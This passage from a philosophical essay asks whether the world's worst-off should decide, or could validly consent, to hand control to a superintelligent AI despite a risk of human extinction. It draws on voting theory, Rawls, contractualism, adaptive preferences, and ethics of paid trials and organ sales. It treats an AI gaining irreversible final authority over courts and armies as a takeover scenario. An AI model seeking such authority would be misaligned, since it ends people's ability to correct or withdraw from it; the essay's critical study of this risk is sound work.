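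The reply therefore works where money is the measure, but not elsewhere. Bostrom compares launch dates using quality-adjusted life years, and a year of good health counts the same in his calculation whoever gets it. The calculation has no bias towards the rich to correct, so giving poor people extra weight would need a separate justification, such as prioritarianism. The same is true of opinions, because a rich person's answer in a poll or a fair ballot already counts the same as a poor person's.

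### Weighting individuals instead

Weights based on each person's own condition avoid the worst of these problems. Equally poor farm workers get equal weight on both sides of the border, homeless people in the rich country count as badly off, and merging countries doesn't change anyone's weight. Individual weights are also more practical than they may seem, because researchers need only a good sample to estimate how a policy would affect badly off people. IDinsight identified and interviewed extremely poor people in places where many could not read. Interviewers could similarly measure income and health in a survey about AI and weight the answers afterwards.

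Households could still understate their income, as governments could, and any single measure would miss some badly off people. Researchers may also have data on who is poor but not on how a policy would affect them. Prest and colleagues expect missing data to prevent agencies from using weights in some cases.

When only national figures exist, weighting benefits by country can be better than not weighting them. In the country where half the people earn a third of the reference income, a loss shared equally should get an average weight of 2.8. The country-level weight of 1.8 is too low, but it is closer than the unweighted value of 1. For opinions, weighting by country can be worse than not weighting. In the opening example, approval was 53% both when everyone counted equally and when poor individuals got more weight, but weighting by country raised it to 57%.

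## Letting the worst-off decide for everyone

The strongest form of the argument from living standards has the worst-off make the decision. This goes further than weighting people's interests or opinions, which can still leave the decision to officials or to everyone. A strong claim to be helped does not obviously include a claim to decide. The sickest patient in a hospital may have the strongest claim to the surgeon's time, but that does not entitle him to choose the other patients' operations.

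### Four ways to give the worst-off power

Suppose that 100 people must decide whether to hand control to an AI. Ten of them are the worst-off, and eight of those ten approve. Of the other 90, only 27 approve. These figures are invented, and they are more favourable to the argument than the survey evidence is. With equal votes, the proposal fails with 35% approval. The group could give the worst-off more power in four ways:

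- **Sole authority.** Only the ten worst-off people vote. The proposal passes with 80% approval, although 65 of the 100 people oppose it.
- **A veto.** The proposal needs a majority of all 100 people and a majority of the ten. It fails, because a veto lets the worst-off block a handover but not bring one about.
- **Extra votes.** Each of the ten casts several votes. With two votes each, approval rises only to 39%. With six votes each there is a tie, and with seven the proposal passes by 83 votes to 77.
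- **Votes in proportion to stakes.** Each person's vote counts for more the more the decision affects them, whether they are rich or poor.

The worst-off need so many extra votes because they are a small group. Among the ten of them, supporters outnumber opponents by six, but among everyone else, opponents outnumber supporters by 36. Each worst-off person's vote therefore has to count more than six times for supporters to win. If it counted more than nine times, the ten could outvote everyone else whenever they all agreed, which would be close to giving them sole authority.

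A veto protects the worst-off if comfortable people want to impose AI rule on them, while sole authority and extra votes help them if they want AI rule and comfortable people refuse it.

### Votes in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it, meaning how much the choice affects their interests, not how strongly they feel about it. They point out that democracies already do something like this, since only a town's residents vote on its affairs, and people decide for themselves on matters that affect only them. Equal votes are appropriate when stakes are roughly equal, which they think is the case in most general elections.

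They reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people several votes, because knowing more does not give anyone the right to represent other people's interests. Being poor or ill does not give anyone that right either. If the worst-off should have more votes, it has to be because the decision affects them more.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that if everyone votes for their own interests, and votes are proportional to stakes, the option with the greatest total benefit wins. The system can also give priority to the worse-off. In the case of Ann and Ben, the suburbs are worth ten points more to Ann and the city is worth nine points more to Ben, so Ann would outvote Ben. If stakes are instead calculated from the square roots of wellbeing, Ann's stake is 0.62 and Ben's is 0.77, so Ben would outvote Ann.

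They accept that giving the poor more power may seem odd, but note that tying votes to wealth is not new, since people without property once had no vote. However, they do not recommend such a system, and say it would not obviously be a good remedy for an unequal society.

Whether it would give the worst-off enough votes to decide about AI depends on the risk. In the earlier example based on Bostrom's model, a well-off person has 45 quality-adjusted years left, a badly-off person has 12, and a successful launch gives each of them 60. Their stakes are the changes that a launch would make to the years they can expect:

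| Risk that everyone dies | Well-off person | Badly-off person | Badly-off person's stake compared with the well-off person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | gains 9 | gains 42 | 4.7 times |
| 20% | gains 3 | gains 36 | 12 times |
| 30% | loses 3 | gains 30 | 10 times |
| 50% | loses 15 | gains 18 | 1.2 times |
| 70% | loses 27 | gains 6 | 0.2 times |

The badly-off person's stake is more than six times as large only if the risk is between about 14% and 33%. Above about 53%, the well-off person has more at stake and would get more votes. So people would have to agree on the risk, which is one of the things they disagree about most, before they could agree on the votes. A very large prize would make the votes almost equal. If success gave both people 1,400 years and the risk was 20%, the well-off person could expect to gain 1,075 years and the badly-off person 1,108.

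Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that officials would still need a vote even if they could measure everyone's stakes, because stakes show how much a decision matters to people but not which option they favour. Officials may know, for example, that a new road matters most to the people beside it without knowing whether they want it. This argument does not work for the table, because the calculation that gives the size of each stake also shows whether the person gains or loses. If officials trusted the figures enough to set the weights, they could skip the vote.

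A simpler approach is to compare what each person could lose. If everyone dies, each person loses the rest of their life. Counted in quality-adjusted years, the well-off person loses almost four times as much as the badly-off person. If losing everything instead counts the same for everyone, their stakes are equal, and under the proportionality principle they should have equal votes.

The principle would have a bigger effect on who can vote at all. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think it calls for some kind of world government, because many decisions now affect the whole world. The farm labourer currently has no vote on what AI companies in California do, so an equal vote would give him far more power.

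### Protecting the worst-off without putting them in charge

The philosopher John Rawls gave one of the best-known arguments for putting the worst-off first. He asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, meaning without knowing their own position in it. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes the two principles he thought they would choose. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. This last requirement is called the *difference principle*.

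Rawls's difference principle might allow surgeons to earn more than cleaners if this left the poorest people better off than any alternative would, but it does not let the poorest set everyone's wages. Rawls counted the right to vote among the basic liberties, so his first principle supports equal votes.

Reasoning from behind the veil can even go against what the worst-off want. Rawls thought that people behind it would use maximin, choosing the option with the best worst result. Without a launch, the worst result is the badly-off person's 12 quality-adjusted years. With a launch, the worst result is that everyone dies, so people using maximin would reject a launch at any level of risk. Yet launching is in the badly-off person's interest up to a risk of 80%. The economist John Harsanyi thought that people behind the veil would instead choose the option with the highest average result. If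 they were equally likely to be either person, they would accept a risk of up to about 53%. Rawls designed his principles for the main institutions of a society, so using them to judge a gamble with extinction goes beyond their intended purpose.

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested what people choose for an AI when they do not know their own position. They ran five online studies with 2,508 people in the United Kingdom, and excluded about 400 who failed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees for a small bonus, some in dense fields and others in sparse ones. The other three members were computer programs, but in four of the studies participants were led to believe these were people.

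An AI assistant would also harvest trees for the group, and the participant chose whether its rule would be to help the members with the sparsest fields or to collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the densest. The researchers randomly selected which participants would learn their own position before choosing.

In four of the five studies, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were between 2.2 and 9.3 times as high among people who did not know their position as among people who did. Odds 2.6 times as high, as in the second study, would turn a 50–50 split into 72% support. In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the rules with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no reliable effect. People may need to read a description of a rule before they think about whether it is fair.

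The researchers then moved participants to new positions and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the worst-off would now earn more under the other rule. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen from behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Across the studies, whether participants mentioned fairness predicted their choices better than their attitudes to risk did.

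This is good evidence that not knowing one's position makes people more willing to put the worst-off first, but it provides little evidence about handing over control. Participants chose whom an AI should help, and humans kept the power to set its rule. The largest harvesting bonus was £1.50, and no one's life was at risk. The studies also didn't give the worst-off authority, since people in every position made the choice. Two of the researchers told Nautilus, in *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), that their work was a proof of concept and that choosing principles for AI also requires democratically legitimate methods.

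### A risk that falls on people who refused

The main objection to letting the worst-off decide is that the people who refused would share the risk and could not undo the result. Bostrom compares a launch to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for several months, and his risk of dying grows each day. He might die during surgery, but he might also gain many healthy years. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette because refusing the operation is dangerous too.

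The analogy illustrates the danger of waiting well, but the patient consents only for himself. For the analogy to match an AI launch, the surgeon would have to operate on everyone in the hospital at once, including visitors with healthy hearts. The patient's consent would be no reason to operate on the visitors, however ill he was.

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader similarly complained that Bostrom had left the decision to a utilitarian planner and ignored the patient's preferences. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs could help him make it. He said that with AI, too, one can study what is in people's interests without settling who ought to decide. This is a fair defence of his paper, but it means the analogy cannot show that the worst-off should decide for everyone.

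In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares AI companies to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas AI companies have not asked the people they put at risk.

Requiring everyone's consent would go too far because, as Häggström accepts, nobody could carry out a large project that affected many people if each person had a veto. He therefore asks for the consent of the population as a whole, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. His later essay *Full speed ahead!* objects that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent, and asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. A ballot restricted to the worst-off would fall short of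 this standard. In the example of 100 people, it would approve a handover that 65 of them reject.

Voters would also need to know how many launches they were approving. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2% risk of extinction for the benefits of AI. If companies treated 2% as acceptable for each new model, humanity's chance of surviving 35 launches would be slightly under half. The labourer might reasonably accept the first launch but refuse to approve all 35.

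### Comparing individual complaints

The objection so far concerns consent. *Contractualism*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, offers a way to ask whether a risk is fair to each person even if some refuse it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) describes a natural way to apply this, which is to identify the person with the strongest complaint against each option and choose the option whose strongest complaint is weakest.

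In one of Scanlon's examples, an accident at a television station leaves a worker called Jones receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes and upset millions of viewers. A utilitarian might have to conclude that the viewers' combined annoyance outweighs his pain. A contractualist compares Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately, and no viewer's is nearly as strong.

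This seems to help the labourer, because comfortable people cannot outweigh his complaint just by outnumbering him. But the people who oppose the gamble would risk their lives rather than miss a football match, so the comparison depends on how contractualists treat risk.

Contractualists, like prioritarians, can apply their theory ex ante, to people's prospects, or ex post, to final outcomes. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante approach with a case in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of death. The second vaccine gives every child better prospects, so Frick thinks it is justifiable to each of them, although about 1,000 will probably die. But if doctors already knew which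 1,000 children would die, those children would have a decisive complaint against it.

On the ex post approach, a child who died would have a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg. James (2012) sees a dilemma here in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*. Objections based on outcomes would make most public policy hard to justify, since almost any large policy will kill someone. But if only prospects count, it is unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

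For the AI gamble, the ex ante approach at first favours the badly off more than a sum of everyone's interests would. At a risk of 50%, the well-off person loses 15 quality-adjusted years if the AI is launched, and the badly-off person loses 18 if it is not. The badly-off person therefore has the stronger complaint, and would have it at any risk below about 53%, even if nine people in ten were well-off. In that population, a utilitarian, who goes by that sum, would accept a risk of only about 30%.

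The result changes when the comparison includes the healthy nine-year-old, who would live to 81 without a launch and to 100 if one succeeded. At a 50% risk, the child loses about 26 years on average by launching, which is more than the badly-off person loses if nobody launches. Including even one such child lowers the highest acceptable risk to about 44%. Contractualism gives the strongest protection to whoever has the most to lose, and that person may be young and comfortable.

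In one of Steuwer's cases, a cloud of dust will drift over 40 million Californians and kill the one person with a particular genetic trait. Nobody knows who has the trait, so each Californian seems to face only a tiny risk. Steuwer argues that the person with the trait still has a full complaint, because their fate is already settled. People whom an AI launch would leave out may be in the same position. If the labourer's village will certainly never receive the cure, the launch offers him only danger, and he has a strong complaint against it even if nobody yet knows which villages will miss out.

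### Children and people not yet born

Children cannot vote in any of these ballots. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think adults should represent children's interests as trustees. On major political questions, they would give this role to all voters instead of giving parents extra votes, since parents are not especially good judges of their children's long-term political interests. If only the worst-off could vote, they would be trustees for every child in the world. The nine-year-old's parents would have no say in a gamble with the child's life unless they were among the worst-off.

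Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the case for shared representation is even stronger for future generations, whom Bostrom's analysis excludes. Häggström objects that he cares about future generations and that an analysis of what is good for people now alive ignores this concern. He also thinks Bostrom is responsible for a reckless conclusion even if he presents it as what follows from one perspective, because Bostrom chose which perspective to publish first.

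In the online discussion, Bostrom said that he would not necessarily endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, so it is worth working out separately. He also argued that real governments are closer to serving their current citizens than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live. For example, they spend much more on present citizens than on preventing climate change, and they often leave debts to their successors.

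A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. The critic expected almost any politician to call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, even though nobody alive would lose a year of life. The critic also thought that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality, and we might not exist if they had followed it. These are strong reasons not to let a person-affecting calculation settle the matter alone. They also apply to the labourer's vote, because neither his poverty nor the accountant's comfort is a licence to end humanity.

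Contractualists struggle to explain what is wrong with preventing future generations, because people who never exist have no complaints. But if a handover goes as planned, future people would exist, and would live under an AI that their ancestors chose and they could not remove. They could complain about this even on a person-affecting view, if they would have existed anyway. A vote among the worst-off, or among everyone now alive, would not answer that complaint.

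### The people who die while others wait

The objection about consent also applies to delay. Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths, then people who refuse to launch it leave others to die who never agreed to wait. The labourer did not consent to kidney failure, or to the accountant's decision to delay the cure. A rule that requires everyone's consent for change but none for delay favours people who can wait without serious harm.

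A one-year delay would cause only some of the 62 million deaths. Some of those people would have died before treatments reached them, some would never have been able to get the treatments, and others would have died if the launch had failed. But even a small fraction of 62 million is a very large number of deaths, so supporters of delay cannot treat waiting as harmless.

People who favor slowing AI can still argue that failing to save someone is less serious than killing them. In online debates, people disagree about whether delay counts as harm. One defender of faster progress compared a government that restricts AI research to a gunman who stops a surgeon from saving a patient. The defender thought that officials who forcibly blocked a cure would harm patients, just as the gunman clearly does.

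A critic also argued that a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure has not harmed the patients it would have saved, and neither has an agency that refuses to fund the research, whereas a factory that gives people cancer has harmed them. The critic pointed out that a surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms the patient without using force, so force cannot be what separates harming from failing to help.

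A company that chooses to wait is like the scientist who retires. A government that bans the launch looks more like the gunman, but that comparison leaves out the government's reason for acting. If the surgeon's method might kill everyone in the hospital, someone who stops him is protecting the other patients. Whether a ban wrongs the labourer depends largely on how dangerous the launch is. The ban would be hard to defend to him if the danger were one in a billion, but if it were one in five, the accountant could reasonably say that his need for treatment does not give him a right to risk her life.

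Her answer is weaker if she does nothing else for him. The labourer lives a day's travel from the nearest dialysis machine, and a nearer one would help him without endangering anyone. People who ask him to wait for safer AI have a stronger case if they also pay for treatments that already exist.

### Whether votes should be equal

Giving the worst-off extra votes or sole authority also conflicts with *political equality*, the principle that citizens should have equal power over shared decisions. Unequal votes give some adults higher standing than others.

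The best reply is that equal votes can fail to treat people as equals. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that it is disrespectful to let people whom a decision hardly affects impose it on people it affects greatly. If a whole country voted on whether to close one village's only clinic, people who would never need it could easily outvote the villagers. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that majority rule can conflict with political equality, because members of a group that is always in the minority have less power than everyone else. The worst-off may be such a group. In the example of 100 people, the ten worst-off will lose whenever the other 90 mostly agree.

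This is a good reason to give the worst-off more power over clinics, food aid and the distribution of AI's benefits. It is a weaker reason to give them more power over whether to launch, because the launch also puts the other 90 people's lives at risk. *Having Enough of a Say* (2025) discusses the view, held by some philosophers, that people need enough of a say rather than an equal one. On that view, a few extra votes for the worst-off might be acceptable, but sole authority would not be, because it would leave everyone else with no say.

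Tanasoca, in *Proportionality in its place*, considers keeping one vote per person but having voters weigh each other's stakes in their own deliberation. Before voting, the accountant would consider how much the decision matters to the labourer, and he would do the same for her. The weakness is that nobody can make her do this.

A veto for the worst-off as a group would protect them more reliably. Everyone would have one vote, and a handover would need a majority of all voters and a majority of the worst-off. This departs from strict equality, but a minority could never impose the gamble on everyone else. The veto would not help the labourer if he wanted the gamble, because in the example 16 more people would have to change their minds before it could go ahead.

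## Whether consent given under hardship settles the matter

Suppose a good survey found that most of the worst-off would accept AI control, even at some risk that everyone dies. This would be strong evidence of what they want, but it might not justify going ahead, both because other people would share the risk and because hardship may weaken the moral force of their consent. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) argues that everyone should accept that consent can make an enormous moral difference, such as turning a theft into a gift, but that its force depends on the circumstances in which people give it. For example, a man who hands his wallet to a robber does not make the robber its owner.

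### Preferences shaped by a lack of options

In an old fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes tells himself that they are sour and stops wanting them. In *Sour grapes*, Elster (1983) calls this an *adaptive preference*, a preference shaped by a lack of options. A utilitarian who only wants to satisfy preferences might think that keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm. Elster objects that the fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he cannot have them, so his opinion of them cannot justify keeping them from him.

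The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns compares several accounts of adaptive preferences in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Elster describes an unconscious process that eases the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. The economist Amartya Sen is more concerned with the result, which is that hungry and sick people can report being happy because they have learned to expect little. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applies the term to people who do not want basic goods because injustice, ignorance or habit has distorted their wishes. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy.

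The farm labourer's acceptance need not be adaptive in any of these senses. He may want the same long, healthy life as the accountant and see only one way to get it. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* gives the example of a mother who cannot feed her daughter and believes that the girl will survive only by marrying a man with a stable income. Some theorists would call the mother's preference for the marriage adaptive, but the paper argues that it is a forced trade-off. One way to tell the two apart is to see what she chooses when she has a better option. If she was making the best of a bad situation, she will call off the wedding once she has enough food, whereas if her preference was adaptive, she might still go ahead with it.

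Adaptation could bias people's answers about AI in either direction. People who gave up hope of a cure long ago may no longer want one enough to take a risk that is in their interest. People who have never been able to remove a ruler may have stopped wanting a say in government, and may give an AI powers they would have valued if they had ever had them. Comfortable people adapt too. Nobody has ever had the option of living for centuries, so if the accountant says that 85 years is enough, that could also be because more was never available.

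It is unclear how common adaptation is. Robeyns describes a study of people born in Britain in 1970, in which past deprivation strongly influenced whether 16-year-olds stayed in full-time education, even when they were able to stay. But she cites a review of research on poor countries that found only limited support for adaptation. Anyone who assumes that poor people's preferences are adaptive is likely to be wrong in many cases.

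### The danger of dismissing poor people's choices

The philosopher Serene Khader thinks adaptive preferences are real but warns that outsiders easily see them where there are none. They may treat a choice as a sign of what someone values when it mostly reflects a lack of alternatives. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* explains that choices show how a person ranks the available options, but not how they would rank options they don't have. If the labourer accepts AI rule, an outsider might conclude that he cares little about democracy, when he has had to choose between a say in government and his life.

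Khader also warns that outsiders can misread trade-offs between parts of a good life, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. A grandmother who turns down centuries of life because she wants to die at home among her family may seem resigned to an outsider, but she may disagree with them about what makes a life complete.

Theories of autonomy can encourage the same mistake. An essay in The Philosopher argues that if we define oppression as a lack of autonomy, we will probably conclude that poor women are bad judges of what should happen to them. Enoch does think preferences shaped by injustice are less autonomous than others, which weakens the case against interfering with them. But he distinguishes living by one's deepest commitments from having the last word. Overruling people for their own good takes away their last word, even if injustice shaped what they want,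 which is one reason his political conclusions are tentative.

The charge of paternalism is therefore serious when officials tell the labourer that he does not really want the gamble, or that it would be bad for him. Paternalism means overruling people for their own good, so the charge does not apply to someone who stops the gamble to protect the accountant.

### Payment for risky medical trials

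Medical ethicists have argued for decades about offers that appeal mainly to people in need. One example is paying volunteers to join challenge trials, in which researchers infect healthy people to test vaccines. Critics worry that payment makes poor people's consent invalid by coercing them or clouding their judgement.

Wertheimer (2012), in *Coercion and Undue Inducement in Research*, argues that payment never coerces, because coercion that invalidates consent requires a threat to harm someone who refuses, whereas an offer adds to their options. Having no reasonable alternative does not by itself invalidate consent. A patient who agrees to surgery because she would otherwise die still gives valid consent.

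Wertheimer's hardest case is Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a rare metabolic disorder, who died in 1999 four days after researchers gave him an experimental gene therapy. They had planned to test it on dying newborns, but were persuaded to use adults, who could consent for themselves. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan thought that parents of dying infants could not give informed consent because their child's disease coerced them. Wertheimer disagrees, and his surgery example gives good reason to. If desperation alone invalidated consent, doctors could not rely on the consent of anyone with a fatal illness. *Compensation for cures* does not go as far as Wertheimer. It defends high payments in challenge trials but accepts that desperation can make consent invalid.

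An *undue inducement* is an offer so attractive that it distorts a person's judgement, for example by making them think about the money and ignore the risk. They may then agree to something against their interests.

Grimwade, Savulescu and colleagues (2020), in *Payment in challenge studies*, make a strong case for paying volunteers for risk as well as time, as employers do in dangerous jobs. They think underpaying volunteers is a greater danger than overpaying them, because it takes advantage of people with little bargaining power. They also think undue inducement is unlikely, because ethics boards should already have rejected any trial with unreasonable risks, and a trial that is reasonable to join unpaid is still reasonable to join for money. They cite studies in which high payments made people examine the risks more carefully. In their own survey of 264 British adults, 92% thought payment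 should reflect risk, although 72% also thought large sums could impair people's judgement.

The best recent argument against large payments comes from Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*. They accept that payment does not seem to distort how people see risks, but object that large payments can make consent less voluntary. A woman who distrusts the researchers may understand the risks, want to refuse, and enrol because she cannot turn down the money. Al, Brehaut and colleagues also worry that poor people will carry the burdens of research that benefits the rich. They would limit incentives to about €100, on top of expenses and compensation for time and inconvenience. They admit that there is little direct evidence about voluntariness, and suggest checking whether larger incentives lead more participants to drop out or regret joining.

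Researchers who recruit volunteers in poor places face two dangers at once. *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study*, about a trial in Kenya, warns that people with unmet needs may find an offer difficult to refuse, but also that low payments can exploit them.

The argument for generous payment depends on someone having checked that the risk is reasonable before volunteers hear about the money. The most dangerous trial described in Grimwade and colleagues' survey had a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. A one-in-five risk of catastrophe is 200 times as high, and no ethics board has approved it. So even if Grimwade and colleagues are right about medical trials, the labourer's acceptance wouldn't necessarily make the AI gamble reasonable.

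### Kidney sales

More than 100,000 Americans are waiting for an organ transplant, and 17 of them die each day. A legal market in kidneys might save many of them and give poor people money they badly need. In *Is It Ethical for Patients with Renal Disease to Purchase Kidneys*, Bakdash asks readers to imagine choosing between selling a kidney and letting their children starve. If selling is a parent's best option, a ban seems to leave the family worse off.

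Rippon (2014), in *Imposing options on people in poverty*, replies that having the option to sell can be harmful. Creditors, welfare officials and relatives may expect people to sell their kidneys once sales are allowed. A poor person might then do better by selling than by refusing, but better still if nobody could sell. A ban could therefore be good for poor people by their own standards, even if they would choose sensibly without one. Radcliffe-Richards, in *Commentary by Janet Radcliffe-Richards on Simon Rippon*, calls his article probably the best defence of a ban on organ sales, although she has defended such sales herself.

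Thaysen and Sønderholm (2024), in *Organ Markets, Options, and an Over-Inclusiveness Objection*, argue that Rippon's reasoning would rule out too much. Donating a kidney carries about a 1 in 3,000 risk of death. American crop workers have about a 1 in 4,800 chance of dying at work each year, so two years of crop work carry a higher risk of death than the operation. By Rippon's reasoning, the United States would be doing poor Mexicans a favour by keeping them out of those jobs. Thaysen and Sønderholm accept that new options put pressure on poor people, but they mainly blame rules that require people to use up every legal source of income before they can get help.

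This reply is convincing because a government could legalise kidney sales and still ignore kidneys when deciding who qualifies for benefits. The pressure Rippon describes could also arise with AI. If people came to see AI control as the way out of poverty, donors might stop paying for clinics in a country that voted against it, on the grounds that its people had turned down their chance.

### Which objection fits an offer of AI control

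Offering the labourer AI control and a cure is not coercion, as long as his life goes on as before if he refuses. It would become coercion if the government threatened to close the clinic in any village that voted no.

Undue inducement is more likely. A long, healthy life without want is about as attractive as an offer can be, and someone might think of nothing else. But if the labourer can explain the odds and what would happen if the gamble failed, and still accepts, there is little reason to think the offer has distorted his judgement. Many people would need help to understand the gamble that well, since most respondents in GiveWell's survey could not compare two small risks.

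*Exploitation* means taking unfair advantage of someone, and it can happen even when both sides gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a seller who charges a lost hiker $1,000 for a bottle of water in the desert. The hiker gains from the deal, but less than he would at a fair price. An AI company could exploit the labourer by offering him a cure in return for his support, even if he gained.

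A fair deal is hard to define. Splitting the gains equally does not work, because a hiker who values his life at $1 million would already get 99.9% of them. By that measure, a labourer who gained centuries of life would be exploiting the company. It is more useful to ask why the labourer needs the deal so badly. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a tourist whose hotel room has been burgled must quickly sell her $1,000 phone for far less than it is worth. The price seems unfair because a crime left her no time to find a better one. Kidney failure is not a crime, but leaving the district's dialysis machine broken since March may be an injustice.

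The company's terms might also be unfair because they make the cure conditional on giving an AI control. AI could help researchers find treatments while people remained in charge. A company that would release a cure only in return for an AI's final authority over the courts and the army would be demanding much more than the cure requires. Exploitation is therefore the objection that fits best if someone sets the terms and gains from them. If nobody does, the labourer might still have a complaint against those who left him without treatment.

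### What else the worst-off could have had

*Exploitation's Grounding Problem* discusses a puzzle about offers like these. If it is permissible to leave someone with their next best option, how can it be wrong to offer them something better? The labourer can reply that it may not be permissible to leave him as he is if other people could treat him at modest cost. His acceptance would then show that he prefers the gamble to neglect, but not that he prefers it to the treatment he should have had.

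The strength of this objection depends on how far help would change people's choices. In the earlier choice between launching today at a 20% risk and launching in five years at a 10% risk, the badly-off person was better off launching today, because they had only an 85% chance of surviving the wait. If clean water and a working clinic raised that chance above 89%, they would be better off waiting (0.89 × 0.9 is about 0.8).

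The labourer is much sicker. Suppose he has a 20% chance of surviving five years without treatment and a 60% chance with dialysis nearby. Dialysis would raise his chance of surviving both the wait and the launch from 18% to 54%, but launching today would give him an 80% chance. So modest help could change what is best for many poor people, but not for some of the sickest.

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence, the AI researchers Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gambling on superintelligence now or never benefiting from it is a false choice. People could instead take the time to make it safe. Rushing would not save the sick, they argue, because a failed launch would kill them along with everyone else. They think sick people have better hopes in ordinary medical research, in AI designed for narrow medical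 tasks, and in preserving people's brains until future doctors can revive them. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

Much of this argument depends on their belief that a launch soon would almost certainly fail. If the risk of failure were 95%, a launch would give a dying patient a one-in-twenty chance of being saved, and other treatments might offer more hope. If the risk were 20%, few treatments for a fatal illness would offer a better chance. Humanity can wait for safer AI, but someone with a year to live would probably not survive a ten-year delay. Brain preservation is meant to help such people, but nobody has yet revived a preserved human brain, and a man who cannot get dialysis is unlikely to be offered preservation.

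The labourer could also reply that dialysis has existed for decades and he still cannot get it. Asking him to wait means asking him to rely on people who have already failed him, and others will die during the delay. This is a strong reply from him, because he has to choose among the options he has, not the ones he should have had. But a rich government that refused to pay for clinics cannot use his lack of treatment to justify endangering everyone, because it could provide the treatment itself.

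### When acceptance would count for more

The worst-off's acceptance would carry more weight if they had accurate information, a real share in the gains, other ways out of hardship and the power to withdraw. A carefully regulated system of paid kidney donation could meet most of these conditions. *An Even Fairer Exchange*, which proposes such a system for England, suggests long waiting periods and interviews with an independent assessor who looks for signs of coercion. An irreversible transfer of control would find the conditions much harder to meet:

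| Condition | Paid kidney donation | Irreversible transfer of control to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate information | Surgeons know the death rate from past operations | There are no past cases, and experts disagree about the risk |
| A real share in the gains | Donors can go to court if nobody pays them | Some benefits could come first, but people could not enforce later promises |
| Other ways out of hardship | Governments could provide them | Governments could provide them before asking anyone to accept |
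| Power to withdraw | Donors can change their minds until the operation | People could change their minds only until the transfer |

Consent to something irreversible can still be valid, as it is when someone donates a kidney. But donors keep control over the rest of their lives. Giving an AI final authority is more like selling oneself into slavery, which most people would forbid even if the seller was willing and well informed, because it ends the seller's power to refuse anything later. The comparison is imperfect, since a benevolent AI might let people live as they liked, but their freedom would last only as long as the AI allowed it. Regret is one of the warning signs that Al and colleagues would look for, but it would come too late for people to withdraw their consent.

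If a transfer of authority to an AI ended after five years unless people renewed it, they could withdraw, provided that they could still make the AI step down. The labourer could then agree to the transfer without deciding for his grandchildren.

The lack of other ways out of hardship is the problem that governments and donors could do most to fix. They could repair the dialysis machine, pay for the labourer's treatment and then ask him about the gamble again. If he now refused, his earlier acceptance would have been mainly a way to get treatment. If he still accepted, they would have much better evidence that he wanted to live in a world run by AI.
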